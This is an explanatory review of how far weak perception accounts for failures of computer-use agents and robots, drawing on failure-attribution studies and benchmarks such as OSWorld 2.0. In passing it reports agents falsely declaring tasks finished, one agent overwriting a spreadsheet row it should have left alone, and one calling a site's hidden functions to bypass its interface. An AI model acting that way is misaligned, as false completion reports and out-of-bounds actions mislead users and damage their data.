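# How far weak perception limits computer-use agents and robots

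## What perception is in an agent, and how its share of failure is measured

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Some agents operate software, and others move a robot arm or drive a car. All of them must work out what is in front of them before they can act on it, and they often get it wrong. Perception means turning pixels or other sensor data into a correct account of what is present, where it is and what state it is in.

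The share of agents' failures that comes from weak perception affects how fast agents could improve, because the larger that share, the more capable better vision alone would make them. Weak perception also prevents some systems from doing harmful things, and that protection shrinks as their vision improves.

A computer-use agent operates software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and often through code or a command line as well. It is usually built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the observations, tools and memory. Many programs also provide an accessibility tree, a text list of on-screen controls intended for screen readers, which an agent can read instead of the image. Some robots use the same kind of model to write commands for the arm. Others use a vision-language-action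 model, which takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements.

### One turn of the loop

Agents repeat a loop of observing, building a state, planning, acting and checking. Suppose a computer-use agent has to export the March sales table as a PDF. The harness sends it a screenshot. The agent uses the screenshot to build a state (the file is open, the March tab is active, no dialog is in the way). It then decides to use the Export button, clicks it, and looks at the next screenshot to see whether anything happened.

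Each stage can fail in its own way. An agent that misreads "May" as "Mar" has made a perception error. Grounding means matching a description or intention, such as "the Export button", to the right object or coordinates, and it fails when the agent clicks the neighbouring Import button instead. State tracking means keeping the account of the task and its surroundings correct over many steps, including what is no longer visible. It fails when an agent loses count and exports the same table twice. An agent makes a planning error if it exports the table before applying the filter that the user asked for. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a real failure at the checking stage, in which an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

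Robots add physical control, which means carrying out a correct decision through movement and contact. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated laboratory where a robot arm with three cameras performs 35 science experiments. In one, the agent must find the stiffness of a spring. It must load a tray with weights, read a ruler at four or more loads while the tray is at rest, calculate the stiffness, and put everything back. Misreading the ruler is a perception error, forgetting which weights are on the tray is a state-tracking error, and stopping after two loads is a planning error. Letting a weight slip out of the gripper is a control error, and submitting the answer with a weight lying on the bench is a failure to check.

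### Two cases on the border

Suppose an agent correctly locates a button in a screenshot and clicks that spot, but a banner has since loaded and pushed the button down. A flawless reader of still images would make the same mistake, while an agent that watched the screen continuously might not, so whether this is a perception failure depends on whether perception means reading a frame or knowing the present state. Both the harness and the model's speed contribute to the error. Dong and colleagues propose a way to measure the effect of speed for controls that soon vanish. The score is (R − r + 1)/R, where R is the number of opportunities to act while the target stays usable and r is the opportunity at which the agent acts correctly. A miss scores zero. The same difficulty arises when a pop-up moves in a desktop benchmark, or when a robot reads a pointer correctly before the tray has come to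 rest.

In the other case, the agent reads a fact correctly and later forgets it. For example, it sees an invoice total of 1,480, switches to another program, and types 1,840 twenty steps later. This is a failure of state tracking, not perception, so better vision would help only if the agent looked at the invoice again.

### Failure attribution

Failure attribution means examining failed runs and assigning each a cause. The answer depends heavily on the list of causes available.

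Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 runs of computer-use agents on web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Human annotators tagged each of the 579 failed runs with one or more of four error types:

- Reasoning and planning: the agent perceives the environment correctly but cannot form a sound plan. Premature stopping and repetitive loops belong here.
- Action: plan and target are right, but the command is not, for instance because the coordinates are off.
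- Perception: the agent misreads text, invents interface elements, or misses cues such as a loading state or an error pop-up.
- Memory: the agent loses or fails to update what it learned earlier.

A fifth tag, "others", covers failures that the agent did not cause. Planning tags appear on 86% of failed runs, but a run can carry several tags, so many of these runs could also contain perception errors.

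Dong and colleagues checked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 15.3% of them the verdict was wrong, because the checker had rejected valid work or the task was impossible as released. They then assigned each of the 122 genuine failures at most one cause, from three tiers: planning and specification (35.2%), execution and grounding (13.9%), and verification and feedback (39.3%). The rest were ambiguous or fitted no tier. Grounding accounts for nine failures and loss of state for two. Perception has no category of its own, so the same perceptual error can be put in quite different categories.

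| What went wrong | Sun and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a figure on the screen | Perception | No category of its own |
| It picks the right button and the wrong coordinates | Action | Grounding (execution tier) |
| It overlooks an error message | Perception | Most likely the verification tier |
| It repeats a useless click | Reasoning and planning | Planning loop if it has no other strategy, verification tier if it does not notice |
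| It loses a value that it had read correctly | Memory | State loss (execution tier) |

The missing category makes a large difference to any estimate of perception's share. The 122 genuine failures include 36 in which the agent repeated an action without noticing that nothing had changed, four missed or incorrect verifications, and five plans built on features that do not exist. Perception would account for 37% of the genuine failures if all 45 were really misreadings, but these categories would add nothing to its share if none were.

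When a failed run contains several errors, most researchers attribute the failure to the earliest decisive one. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if the run would succeed once the mistaken action was replaced with a correct one, with earlier actions left unchanged and later ones adjusted to be correct too. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also uses the earliest error that causes the failure, and Gao and colleagues add that errors the agent itself corrects do not count.

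In most studies, people read logs and imagine the correction instead of rerunning the agent. Three experts labelled failures for Zhang and colleagues, spending about 84 hours on 184 cases, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. *DoVer* (2025) suggests that labelling is hard partly because an agent may abandon an attempt and start again several times within a run, and each attempt has its own point of error.

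The rule also attributes more failures to whichever stage comes first. In screen tasks that is usually perception, so a run with both a misreading and a bad plan counts as a perception failure. In the simulated laboratory, acting comes first, because the arm has to set up the apparatus before there is anything to read. Gao and colleagues attribute 62% to 80% of each agent's failed runs there to acting and 8% to 23% to observing. Some of the runs that failed because the arm dropped a weight would otherwise have failed because the agent misread a ruler.

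### Models as judges

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly give the job to models. Early results were poor, and the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. *DoVer* reports that GPT-4o's score rose from 6% to 24% just from numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' guidance, which suggests that such scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. More recent systems have the model reason about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *DeFA* (2026), a model assesses whether a correct alternative was feasible at a given step and whether it would have rescued the run, but this prediction is not tested by trying the alternative.

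Failure labels made by newer model judges probably undercount perception. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on the simpler question of whether a run succeeded at all. The best model was right 89.7% of the time, and 69.7% of the time on a set of 284 hard cases, which is no better than always answering "fail". On the hard cases, judges missed perception failures most often, followed by action failures. Judges also rely on what the agent wrote. Removing its text record changed 22.7% of verdicts, compared with 5% to 7% for changes to the screenshots. An agent that has misread a screen will usually write a confident but false account of it, and a judge that relies on that account will tend to miss the error. The undercount is an inference, because the test covered whether runs failed, not why.

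Judges disagree more about causes than about verdicts. The two models that Dong and colleagues used as judges reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on verdicts and 0.41 on causes (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a better figure, 0.76, for agreement between the best of four automated judges and human category labels. It still holds that the correct answer is "unresolved" when the evidence cannot separate plausible causes.

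### Oracle substitution

Oracle substitution is an experiment that replaces one component's output with the true answer and measures how much the success rate rises, whereas attribution is done by reading records.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, combine the two methods on three agents that navigate simulated buildings by following written instructions. Whenever the agent's perception, memory, planning or decision differs from a reference answer, they substitute the reference and let the run continue. They attribute the failure to the earliest error whose correction makes the run succeed. Repairing the component identified this way fixed 81% to 97% of failures, and 84% to 86% where that component was perception. Their failure counts do not show how common each cause is in ordinary use, because the program that creates the test cases generates fewer tests of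 capabilities that have already produced many failures. The method also needs a simulator and an expert model, and the reference answers for perception are themselves the output of another image-recognition model.

Gao and colleagues also ran substitutions on the benchmark where they had attributed failures to causes. Giving seven agents true depth measurements and collision-free motion planning changed each agent's success rate by at most 10 points. On five of the tasks, they also gave three agents tools that carried out every physical operation, and success rates rose from 20%, 0% and 0% to 90%, 80% and 70%. There were few runs (the scores for single tasks suggest two each), but chance is unlikely to explain such large gains. In one of the remaining failures, the agent misread a position from an out-of-focus image, an error that earlier runs had ended too soon to reveal.

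The 10 points can't be attributed to perception alone, because depth and motion planning were supplied together. True depth also doesn't help an agent that misreads a display. Extra help can even lower success. When the three agents received a written procedure on top of the executed operations, success fell to 80%, 70% and 40%, because they followed the steps without adapting to the state of the bench. An oracle may also supply more than perception could. A complete list of the objects in a house includes those behind closed doors, which no camera could see, and it makes planning easier too. Finally, a vision-language-action model may have no separate account of the scene for an oracle to replace.

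The size of a gain also depends on the score used. Binary completion is the share of tasks fully completed, while a partial score is the average share of checkpoints met per task. With true depth and motion planning, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate on the laboratory's 30 measuring tasks rose from 40.0% to 46.7%, but its average progress score fell from 62.8 to 61.0. A third measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

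### Why a share of failures overstates the gain

If perception fails on 30 of 100 tasks and planning fails on 20% of the remaining 70, which is 14, then 44 tasks fail and 56 succeed. Under the earliest-error rule, 30 of the 44 failures, or 68%, are tagged "perception".

If perception were perfect, all 100 tasks would reach the planning stage, planning would fail on 20% of them, and 80 would succeed. The gain is 24 points rather than 30 because planning would still fail on six of the 30 misread tasks. Perfect planning with the original perception would add 14 points. The six tasks with both errors need both corrections, so rerunning each failure with one correction at a time would not identify a single cause for them.

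Even 24 is probably too high, because it assumes that planning would fail at the same 20% rate on the tasks the agent misread, and a screen crowded with similar controls is hard both to read and to plan over. If planning would fail on half of those 30 tasks, perfect perception rescues 15 and success reaches 71%. If it would fail on all of them, perfect perception rescues none, even though 68% of the failures are attributed to perception. In general the gain is p(1 − q), where p is the share of tasks on which perception fails and q is the rate at which planning would fail on those same tasks. Tasks that chain many steps, each with its own chance of a misreading, need a fuller model. Failure attribution can estimate p but not q, because the runs in which perception failed ended before the plan was tested.

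## Desktop agents on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 369 tasks run in a live Ubuntu system with nine applications, and 101 of the tasks involve more than one application. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents average roughly 30 steps. After each run, a program checks the state of the machine to determine whether the agent completed the task. In 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24% (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026, *Desktop-Delta Bench*).

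Scores then rose quickly. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects published results, lists 66.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by mid-2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, without using the accessibility tree or code, and the best complete agent system at 90.2%. These later scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2024 because they come from OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 revision of the benchmark. Some of the remaining failures may also be faulty verdicts like those Dong and colleagues found.

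ScreenSpot-Pro (2025) tests only grounding. The model receives one screenshot and an instruction, and must point to the right element. The benchmark has 1,581 of these pairs, from 23 professional desktop applications. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both without tools. It also reports 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, measured on a version with fewer safeguards.

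Agents can therefore find and click most things on an ordinary screen. If misplaced clicks had been the main obstacle to office work, agents should now be able to do much of it.

### The design of OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) tests desktop agents on 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, drawing on online discussions, tutorials and their own work. The agent uses ordinary desktop programs and 31 imitation websites for email, banking, team chat and similar services. The researchers host the sites themselves, so the layout stays the same between runs and the scoring program can read the final state.

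In Task 008, the agent must claim travel expenses for a conference. The account codes are in a policy document, the receipts are in a mailbox, and the agent has to check the charges against a bank account. The employee number appears only in an earlier expense report. One accommodation receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so an agent can easily pick the wrong figure. The run that Yuan and colleagues describe took 493 steps across five applications.

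On some tasks, new emails or chat messages change the requirements while the agent is working. Other tasks leave out necessary information, which the agent should get by asking a simulated user, a model with limited knowledge of the case. Both features are rare in earlier benchmarks.

Every agent sees the desktop through screenshots, although it can also open a terminal and run commands. Each task is scored on an average of 27.25 checkpoints. Most are automatic checks of files and application states, and a model judges the rest, which carry 11.53% of the total score. Small perception errors affect binary completion much more than partial score. A single misread digit on the expense form, for example, might lower the partial score by a few points, but it would turn a completed task into a failure.

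### First results and the effect of length

The best agent in June was Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning and the ability to send several actions at once. It completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% with a partial score of 49.5%. Raising its limit from 150 to 500 steps made almost no difference, so it wasn't simply running out of steps.

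Completion fell steeply on longer tasks. Yuan and colleagues give a breakdown for four models, which does not include Opus 4.8:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
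| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes and above | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are based on only 17 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 5% would complete none of them about 42% of the time.

A long task offers more chances for every kind of error, so the decline does not show which ability is failing. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal misreading at each step. It would avoid one for 30 steps 74% of the time, but for 318 steps only 4% of the time. The same arithmetic would apply if the fatal error were forgetting a constraint.

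The longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 may be enough to explain why agents score lower there than on the original OSWorld, without any new kind of weakness. The leading agents in the June comparison scored 79% to 83% on the original, where tasks take about 30 steps. If the risk of a fatal error at each step stayed the same, they would complete 8% to 14% of tasks that took 318 steps. Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 318 calls, completed 13.9% when it took one action at a time. The estimate is rough because agents can repair some errors and take more steps when they struggle. But errors in perception or anything else that are rare enough to seem harmless on OSWorld could still make agents fail most of the longer tasks.

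### The failure analysis

Yuan and colleagues inspected the runs and concluded that agents mostly carry out individual actions well but fail because they lose track of the overall task.

Agents lose track of constraints they have already read, such as a file format or a naming rule. In the expense task, the agent read the policy, checked the bank charges and submitted the report, but it scored 0.76 because one daily allowance had the wrong location and the attachments were missing some images. Yuan and colleagues suggest that agents keep too much of what they learn only in compressed notes or reasoning, where exact details disappear over hundreds of steps.

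Agents also miss messages that arrive while they work. In Task 035, an accountant's agent fills in a purchase-order form under rules a manager posted in a team chat. While it works, the manager grants an exception for one camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will fill in the form under the old rules. Claude Opus 4.7 missed a late approval, while GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

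Skipped checks are even more common. In an annotation of four models' runs, 75% to 83% were labelled "premature stop / false done", meaning the agent stopped while important work or uncertainty remained. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of each model's activity. Sometimes an agent notices a problem and submits anyway. In a visa application (Task 024), the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000 for a programme that costs $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application, while Opus 4.7 stopped and asked the user for a new certificate.

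The last group of failures involves hidden state, meaning facts that are neither in the instruction nor on any obvious page, such as the employee number in the old expense report. To see which difficulties stopped agents, Yuan and colleagues labelled runs of three models as "handled", "blocked" or "untested" for each of ten kinds of challenge. They conclude that agents are weakest at inferring unstated facts, tracking many items, resolving conflicting sources and keeping up with changes.

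Some of these failures could still begin with perception. In Task 035, the chat messages appear as notifications in the corner of the screen, and an agent might fail to see one, or see it and carry on. Yuan and colleagues treat the miss as a failure to update the state of the task. Sun and colleagues count missing an error pop-up as a perception error, so they might well have tagged this miss the same way. An agent that declares a task finished may also have looked at the result and misread it.

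### The evidence for perception

The same study contains considerable evidence that agents have trouble seeing. Annotators labelled a run as having a visual grounding issue if the agent misread, missed or could not reliably use what was on the screen, including selections and feedback as well as coordinates. They applied this label to 61.1% of MiniMax M3's runs, 52.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 46.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 20.4% of GPT-5.5's. For Sonnet 4.6, these issues were more common than planning errors or drifting goals, which affected 41.7% of runs. GPT-5.5's rate may be lower partly because it worked mainly through code in 71% of its runs.

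These percentages show how often each label was applied, not how often each problem caused a failure. A run can carry several labels, and a visual grounding issue may have cost the agent only a few extra steps. The percentages could also be too low, as with other model judges, because GPT-5.5 assigned the labels from written reports of the runs before people verified them. The two findings are compatible, since visual trouble can be common even if agents often get past it and then fail for another reason.

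The scores by type of challenge also fit poorly with the emphasis on hidden state. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 43.9% on tasks that need visual and spatial precision. It did better on tasks that involve unstated facts (50.4%), many items (52.5%) or conflicting sources (48.0%). Three of the other four models show the same order, while GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% on the visual tasks, close to its scores on the rest. Yuan and colleagues prefer their labels for individual runs because tasks often belong to several groups and a run can fail for a reason unrelated to any of them. Still, the scores give little reason to rank vision below memory as a difficulty for most of these models.

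Many tasks that are easy for people are hard for agents. Yuan and colleagues call a task easy for humans if it should take a skilled person less than 30 minutes. They call it easy for agents if five models average a partial score above 0.7, and hard if they average below 0.3. Only 11.1% of the human-easy tasks were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. The researchers attribute this to demands on perception and interaction. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up or check an edited image, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots can do neither reliably. Yuan and colleagues add that trends in the length of software tasks that agents can complete may therefore carry over only partly to computer use.

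This result is weaker than it looks because the published percentages fit a group of just nine human-easy tasks, with one easy for agents, four medium and four hard. The threshold for counting a task as easy for agents is also high. Two of the five models averaged about 22% across the benchmark. If they scored 22% on a given task, perfect scores from the other three would give a mean of only 0.69, and the task would not count as easy. The comparison shows that agents can fail at short tasks, but not how often they do or how much of the difficulty is visual.

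*Desktop-Delta Bench* directly tests whether a model can perceive what has changed between screenshots. Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing office work on Linux and made 2,013 questions from the recordings. In 463 of the questions, the model must put three screenshots in chronological order. In 105 of those, one image comes from a different recording, and the model must reject it without being warned that it might be there. In the other 1,550 questions, the model sees the screen just before and just after an action and must say what the action was.

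The best scores for ordering were 65.1% without a stray image and 65.7% with one, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Models often repeated the order in which the images appeared. On the questions about actions, they recognised clicks very well (an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect) but drags less well (0.76). When they recognised a drag, they generally located it accurately. Pillai and colleagues conclude that inferring what happened is harder for models than inferring where it happened.

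Ordering screenshots tests reasoning about how documents develop as well as perception. Still, an agent on OSWorld 2.0 has to tell the screen before an action from the screen after it whenever it checks its own work. A saved file may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar, and an agent that overlooks it will either repeat the save or wrongly assume that it succeeded. Part of what Yuan and colleagues classify as poor checking may be an inability to see whether an action worked. A high score on ScreenSpot-Pro does not rule this out.

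### The moving pop-up

In Task 052, the agent must find a Paris hotel on a booking site and select the Deluxe Suite. A promotional pop-up blocks the search results and keeps moving. The agent takes a screenshot, works out the close button's coordinates and clicks, but by then the pop-up has moved. In three successive screenshots it appears in the upper right, the lower left and the middle right, and each click lands on the old position.

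This fault comes mostly from delay rather than weak perception. The agent reads each screenshot correctly, and a model with perfect vision for still images would miss just as often if it were equally slow. Yuan and colleagues describe the fault as a timing failure that extra reasoning cannot fix, and suggest agents that watch the screen continuously. That would improve perception in a broader sense, since the agent would know the screen's present state instead of a past one, but it would also require the model to act faster.

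The agent does make a smaller perception error. It remarks that "the popup keeps reappearing", which suggests that it mistook one moving window for a series of new ones. An agent that recognised the movement could try something else, such as a keyboard command. Recognising it requires comparing screenshots, the skill that *Desktop-Delta Bench* measures.

The obstacle is also less absolute than Yuan and colleagues suggest. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 met the pop-up and still reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 earned full marks, but by reading the site's source code and calling hidden booking functions instead of using the buttons, so its success doesn't show whether the agent can cope with a moving screen. Only six of the 108 tasks have this kind of continuous change, so solving them all would raise the overall score by a few points at most.

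### The engineering drawing

Task 103 gives the agent an engineering drawing of a support bracket and a reference picture, and asks for a matching three-dimensional model in FreeCAD, a design program. The task doesn't require coordinating several applications or watching for messages. In the run Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent studied the side and top views, which show four large mounting holes, two small ones and a central bore. It then wrote a Python script to build the part, compared the result with the picture, and revised the script twice. After 202 steps it had produced a recognisable bracket, which scored 0.35. The holes and overall size were largely right, but the U-shaped slots and the diameter of the main cylinder were wrong.

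Several different faults could produce a wrong diameter:

- The agent misread the number on the drawing, which is a perception error.
- It read the number correctly but attached it to the wrong feature. This is still perception if the drawing made the connection clear, though it may also show a lack of knowledge about how such drawings work.
- It had the right value at first and lost it while rewriting the script, which is a failure of state tracking.
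- It built the part wrongly from correct dimensions and did not measure the result, which is a modelling error followed by a failure to check.

Yuan and colleagues favour different explanations in different places. In their failure analysis, they say that agents read dimensions but fail to keep a stable link between features, dimensions and checks. In their account of the individual run, they blame the difficulty of reading precise dimensions and translating them into geometry. Perception may therefore be part of the fault, but the final score cannot show whether it is. Comparing the numbers in the script with the drawing would show whether the agent had the dimensions right. A better test would be an oracle substitution, in which the agent receives a written list of dimensions and the feature each belongs to. If the score stayed near 0.35, the main problem would be building and checking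 the part.

A video-editing task (Task 053) is a clearer case of weak perception. The agent had to black out every spider in a 19-second game clip and leave everything else untouched. It chose a suitable tool, kept the length and frame rate correct, and scored 0.69. About 8.5 seconds in, it covered the right side of the picture although the spider was on the left. Elsewhere, its box covered roughly 30% of the frame. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lost credit to visual understanding, and here the evidence supports them. A better procedure would also have helped, because the agent estimated positions from a sample of low-resolution frames and could have examined more of them.

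### Scores since June

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen substantially, but many of the newer figures are not comparable with the June results or with one another. The benchmark has had two releases, v2026.06.24 and v2026.08.08, which differ in tasks and grading. Some laboratories use only the offline subset, the tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, records most of these conditions and ranks systems by partial score, whereas Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, charts binary completion. Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the benchmark, reports further results in *Computer Use*.

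| Model | Partial score | Binary completion | Release and subset | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June, all tasks | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not given | Not stated | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Not given | August, offline subset | The benchmark's authors, official settings |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
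| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August, modified tasks | Anthropic, modified grading |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Not given | August, offline subset | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | August, offline subset | OpenAI, best result at any effort |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not given | August, offline subset | OpenAI, maximum effort |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | August, offline subset | Google, best of three runs |
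| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August | Meta, own harness |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists computer use among the areas with the largest gains, but the model's 77.9% is not directly comparable with the other scores because the tasks and grading changed. Steel.dev calculated the GPT-6.1 Sol figure from OpenAI's statement that the model scored 2.1 points below Astra, and Steel.dev has no entry for Claude Opus 5.5. On the offline subset of the August release, Anthropic's Opus 5 and the newest models from OpenAI and Google are within four points of each other.

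The small gaps between laboratories may not mean much, because two results for the same model differ by more, whatever the reason. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort with the same tool setting, once with 31.43% binary completion and a partial score of 68.31%, and once with 44.33% and 77.67%.

The improvement since June is still probably real. Steel.dev reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 puts Opus 4.8 at 55.7%, close to the 54.8% that Yuan and colleagues measured, so the rise of about 15 points to Opus 5 is unlikely to come mainly from a change in settings. Binary completion has also grown, from about a fifth of tasks to roughly a third in the less favourable of Snorkel AI's two results.

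Better grounding seems to explain little of this progress. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the error rate on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two-thirds, from 23.1% to 7.3%. On the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0, the share of credit that the models failed to earn fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. Claude Fable 5 beat Sol by ten points on ScreenSpot-Pro, but its partial score of 66.1% on OSWorld 2.0 is close to Sol's scores of 62.6% to 65.7% in various runs. These models differ in much more than vision, so the comparison can't isolate a cause, but it suggests that finding a named button in a still image is no longer the main limit on desktop agents. There is no comparable series of scores for reading dimensions from a drawing, noticing a new message or recognising that a click had no effect.

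## Studies that assign causes to computer-use failures

Across five studies of complete computer-use runs, the share of failures that researchers attributed to perception or grounding ranged from 0% to 98%.

*OSWorld-Human* measures how efficiently agents work on OSWorld and includes a failure analysis of the GTA1 agent. At each step, OpenAI's o3 proposes several actions and chooses one, and a smaller model, GTA1-7B, finds the coordinates to click. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on five desktop programs in turn and classified the remaining failures.

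*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on instructions in the words of 28 people aged 59 to 84, who told interviewers what they would like an agent to do. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) has 275 data-analysis tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, such as merging sales files and training a model to predict weekly sales. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In some runs the agent also watches video filmed from the user's point of view, but the figure in the table comes from runs with written instructions only.

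| Study | Agent | Failed runs | Who assigned the cause | What the category covers | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld-Human* | GTA1 with o3 | At most 39 | Not stated | A correct plan repeated with wrong coordinates | 23% |
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B after extra training | About 270 | People | Misidentified or mislocated controls | 11.9% |
| Zhan and colleagues | AutoGLM (Phone-9B) | 63 | People | Misplaced taps and incorrect commands | 3.2% |
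| Rahman and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Part of a sample of 150 | People | Poor alignment with the state of the desktop | 98.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 119 | People | The same | 32.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four models | 82 | A model (gpt-6-luna), with people for unclear cases | Acting on a visual detail that the video contradicts | 0% |

Three of the counts are estimates. Xue and colleagues publish only percentages, which are consistent with 270 failures, and the agent's success rates imply about 271 across the 376 test tasks. The percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are consistent with 119 failures, the number of tasks it failed. If GTA1 ran each of its 39 tasks once, its 23% represents at most nine runs.

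### Stronger and weaker models

Rahman and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether grounding's share of failures depends on the model, because they applied one scheme to ten agents. They sorted failures into grounding, terminal use, code and logic. Grounding accounts for 97% to 98% of failures in two small open-source agents and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best performer. The next table converts the shares for six models into tasks lost out of every 100, assuming the inspected failures are typical.

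| Model | Tasks completed | Grounding's share of failures | Lost to grounding, per 100 tasks | Lost to other causes, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 6.6% | 94.4% | 88 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 80.0% | 60 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 43.1% | 34 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 29.8% | 41.7% | 29 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.2% | 39.3% | 36 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.7% | 32.8% | 14 | 29 |

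GPT-4o failed 60 tasks because of grounding errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only 14 for that reason. Failures from all other causes rose from 15 to 29. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at code and logic. It gets past the interface on many more tasks, so it has more chances to make those mistakes.

The figures also suggest that tasks with difficult interfaces tend to be difficult in other ways. GPT-4o fails 38% of the tasks on which it gets past grounding, while GPT-5 fails 58%. GPT-5 completes more tasks overall, so GPT-4o probably gets past grounding mainly on the easier ones. If GPT-4o had perfect grounding and also failed 38% of the other 60 tasks, it would complete 37 of them. If those tasks are harder, it would complete fewer.

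A model's overall success still poorly predicts its grounding share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes only 9% of the tasks, yet its grounding share is close to GPT-5's. GPT-4o completes more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro and has almost twice the grounding share. The share depends on how good a model's grounding is relative to its other skills.

Model size doesn't explain the results either. Qwen3-VL-8B, AutoGLM and UI-TARS-1.5-7B are all small, but their shares are 12%, 3% and 98%. UI-TARS also gets opposite results in different studies. Chen and colleagues labelled 199 of its failures on written instructions and put all of them under "state control", which includes invalid actions and execution errors that the agent never repairs. They put none under perception or the choice of a wrong item.

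The same model completes less than 1% of the data-analysis tasks, but *OSWorld-Human* lists it at 26.9% on OSWorld. A model that could hardly find anything on a screen would not score that high. Some of its failures may come from a poor fit with the harness. In EgoUseBench, for example, agents can select page elements by their numbers in the accessibility tree, but Rahman and colleagues could not give their open-source agents this input.

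### Differences in tasks and test conditions

Rahman and colleagues gave the closed models both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, but gave the open-source agents only the screenshot. Part of the gap between 98% and 33% may therefore reflect this difference in input rather than a difference in perception.

The timing of UI-TARS's errors also casts doubt on the "grounding" label. The first detected error always comes late in the run, and the median is the fifteenth action, the last one permitted. An agent that cannot find the controls should go wrong within its first few clicks. The annotators may have recorded an error only when the agent ran out of actions. If so, some of the runs labeled "grounding" failures could be runs in which the agent made no progress.

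The share of failures attributed to grounding also depends on what else can go wrong. In ElderBench, a user may say only that the sound is too low, and the agent has to work out which setting to change. Zhan and colleagues attribute 57.1% of AutoGLM's failures to misunderstanding the request or pursuing something the phone or the agent could not do, and another 33.3% to planning and state tracking. Only two of the 130 tasks in this analysis failed because of vision or a faulty action.

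Zhan and colleagues also rewrote 100 of the instructions as short, direct commands. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and Qwen3-VL-Flash's from 23 to 46. AutoGLM's failures therefore fell from 63 to 39 without any change to its vision. If the number of visual errors stayed the same, their share of failures grew by more than half.

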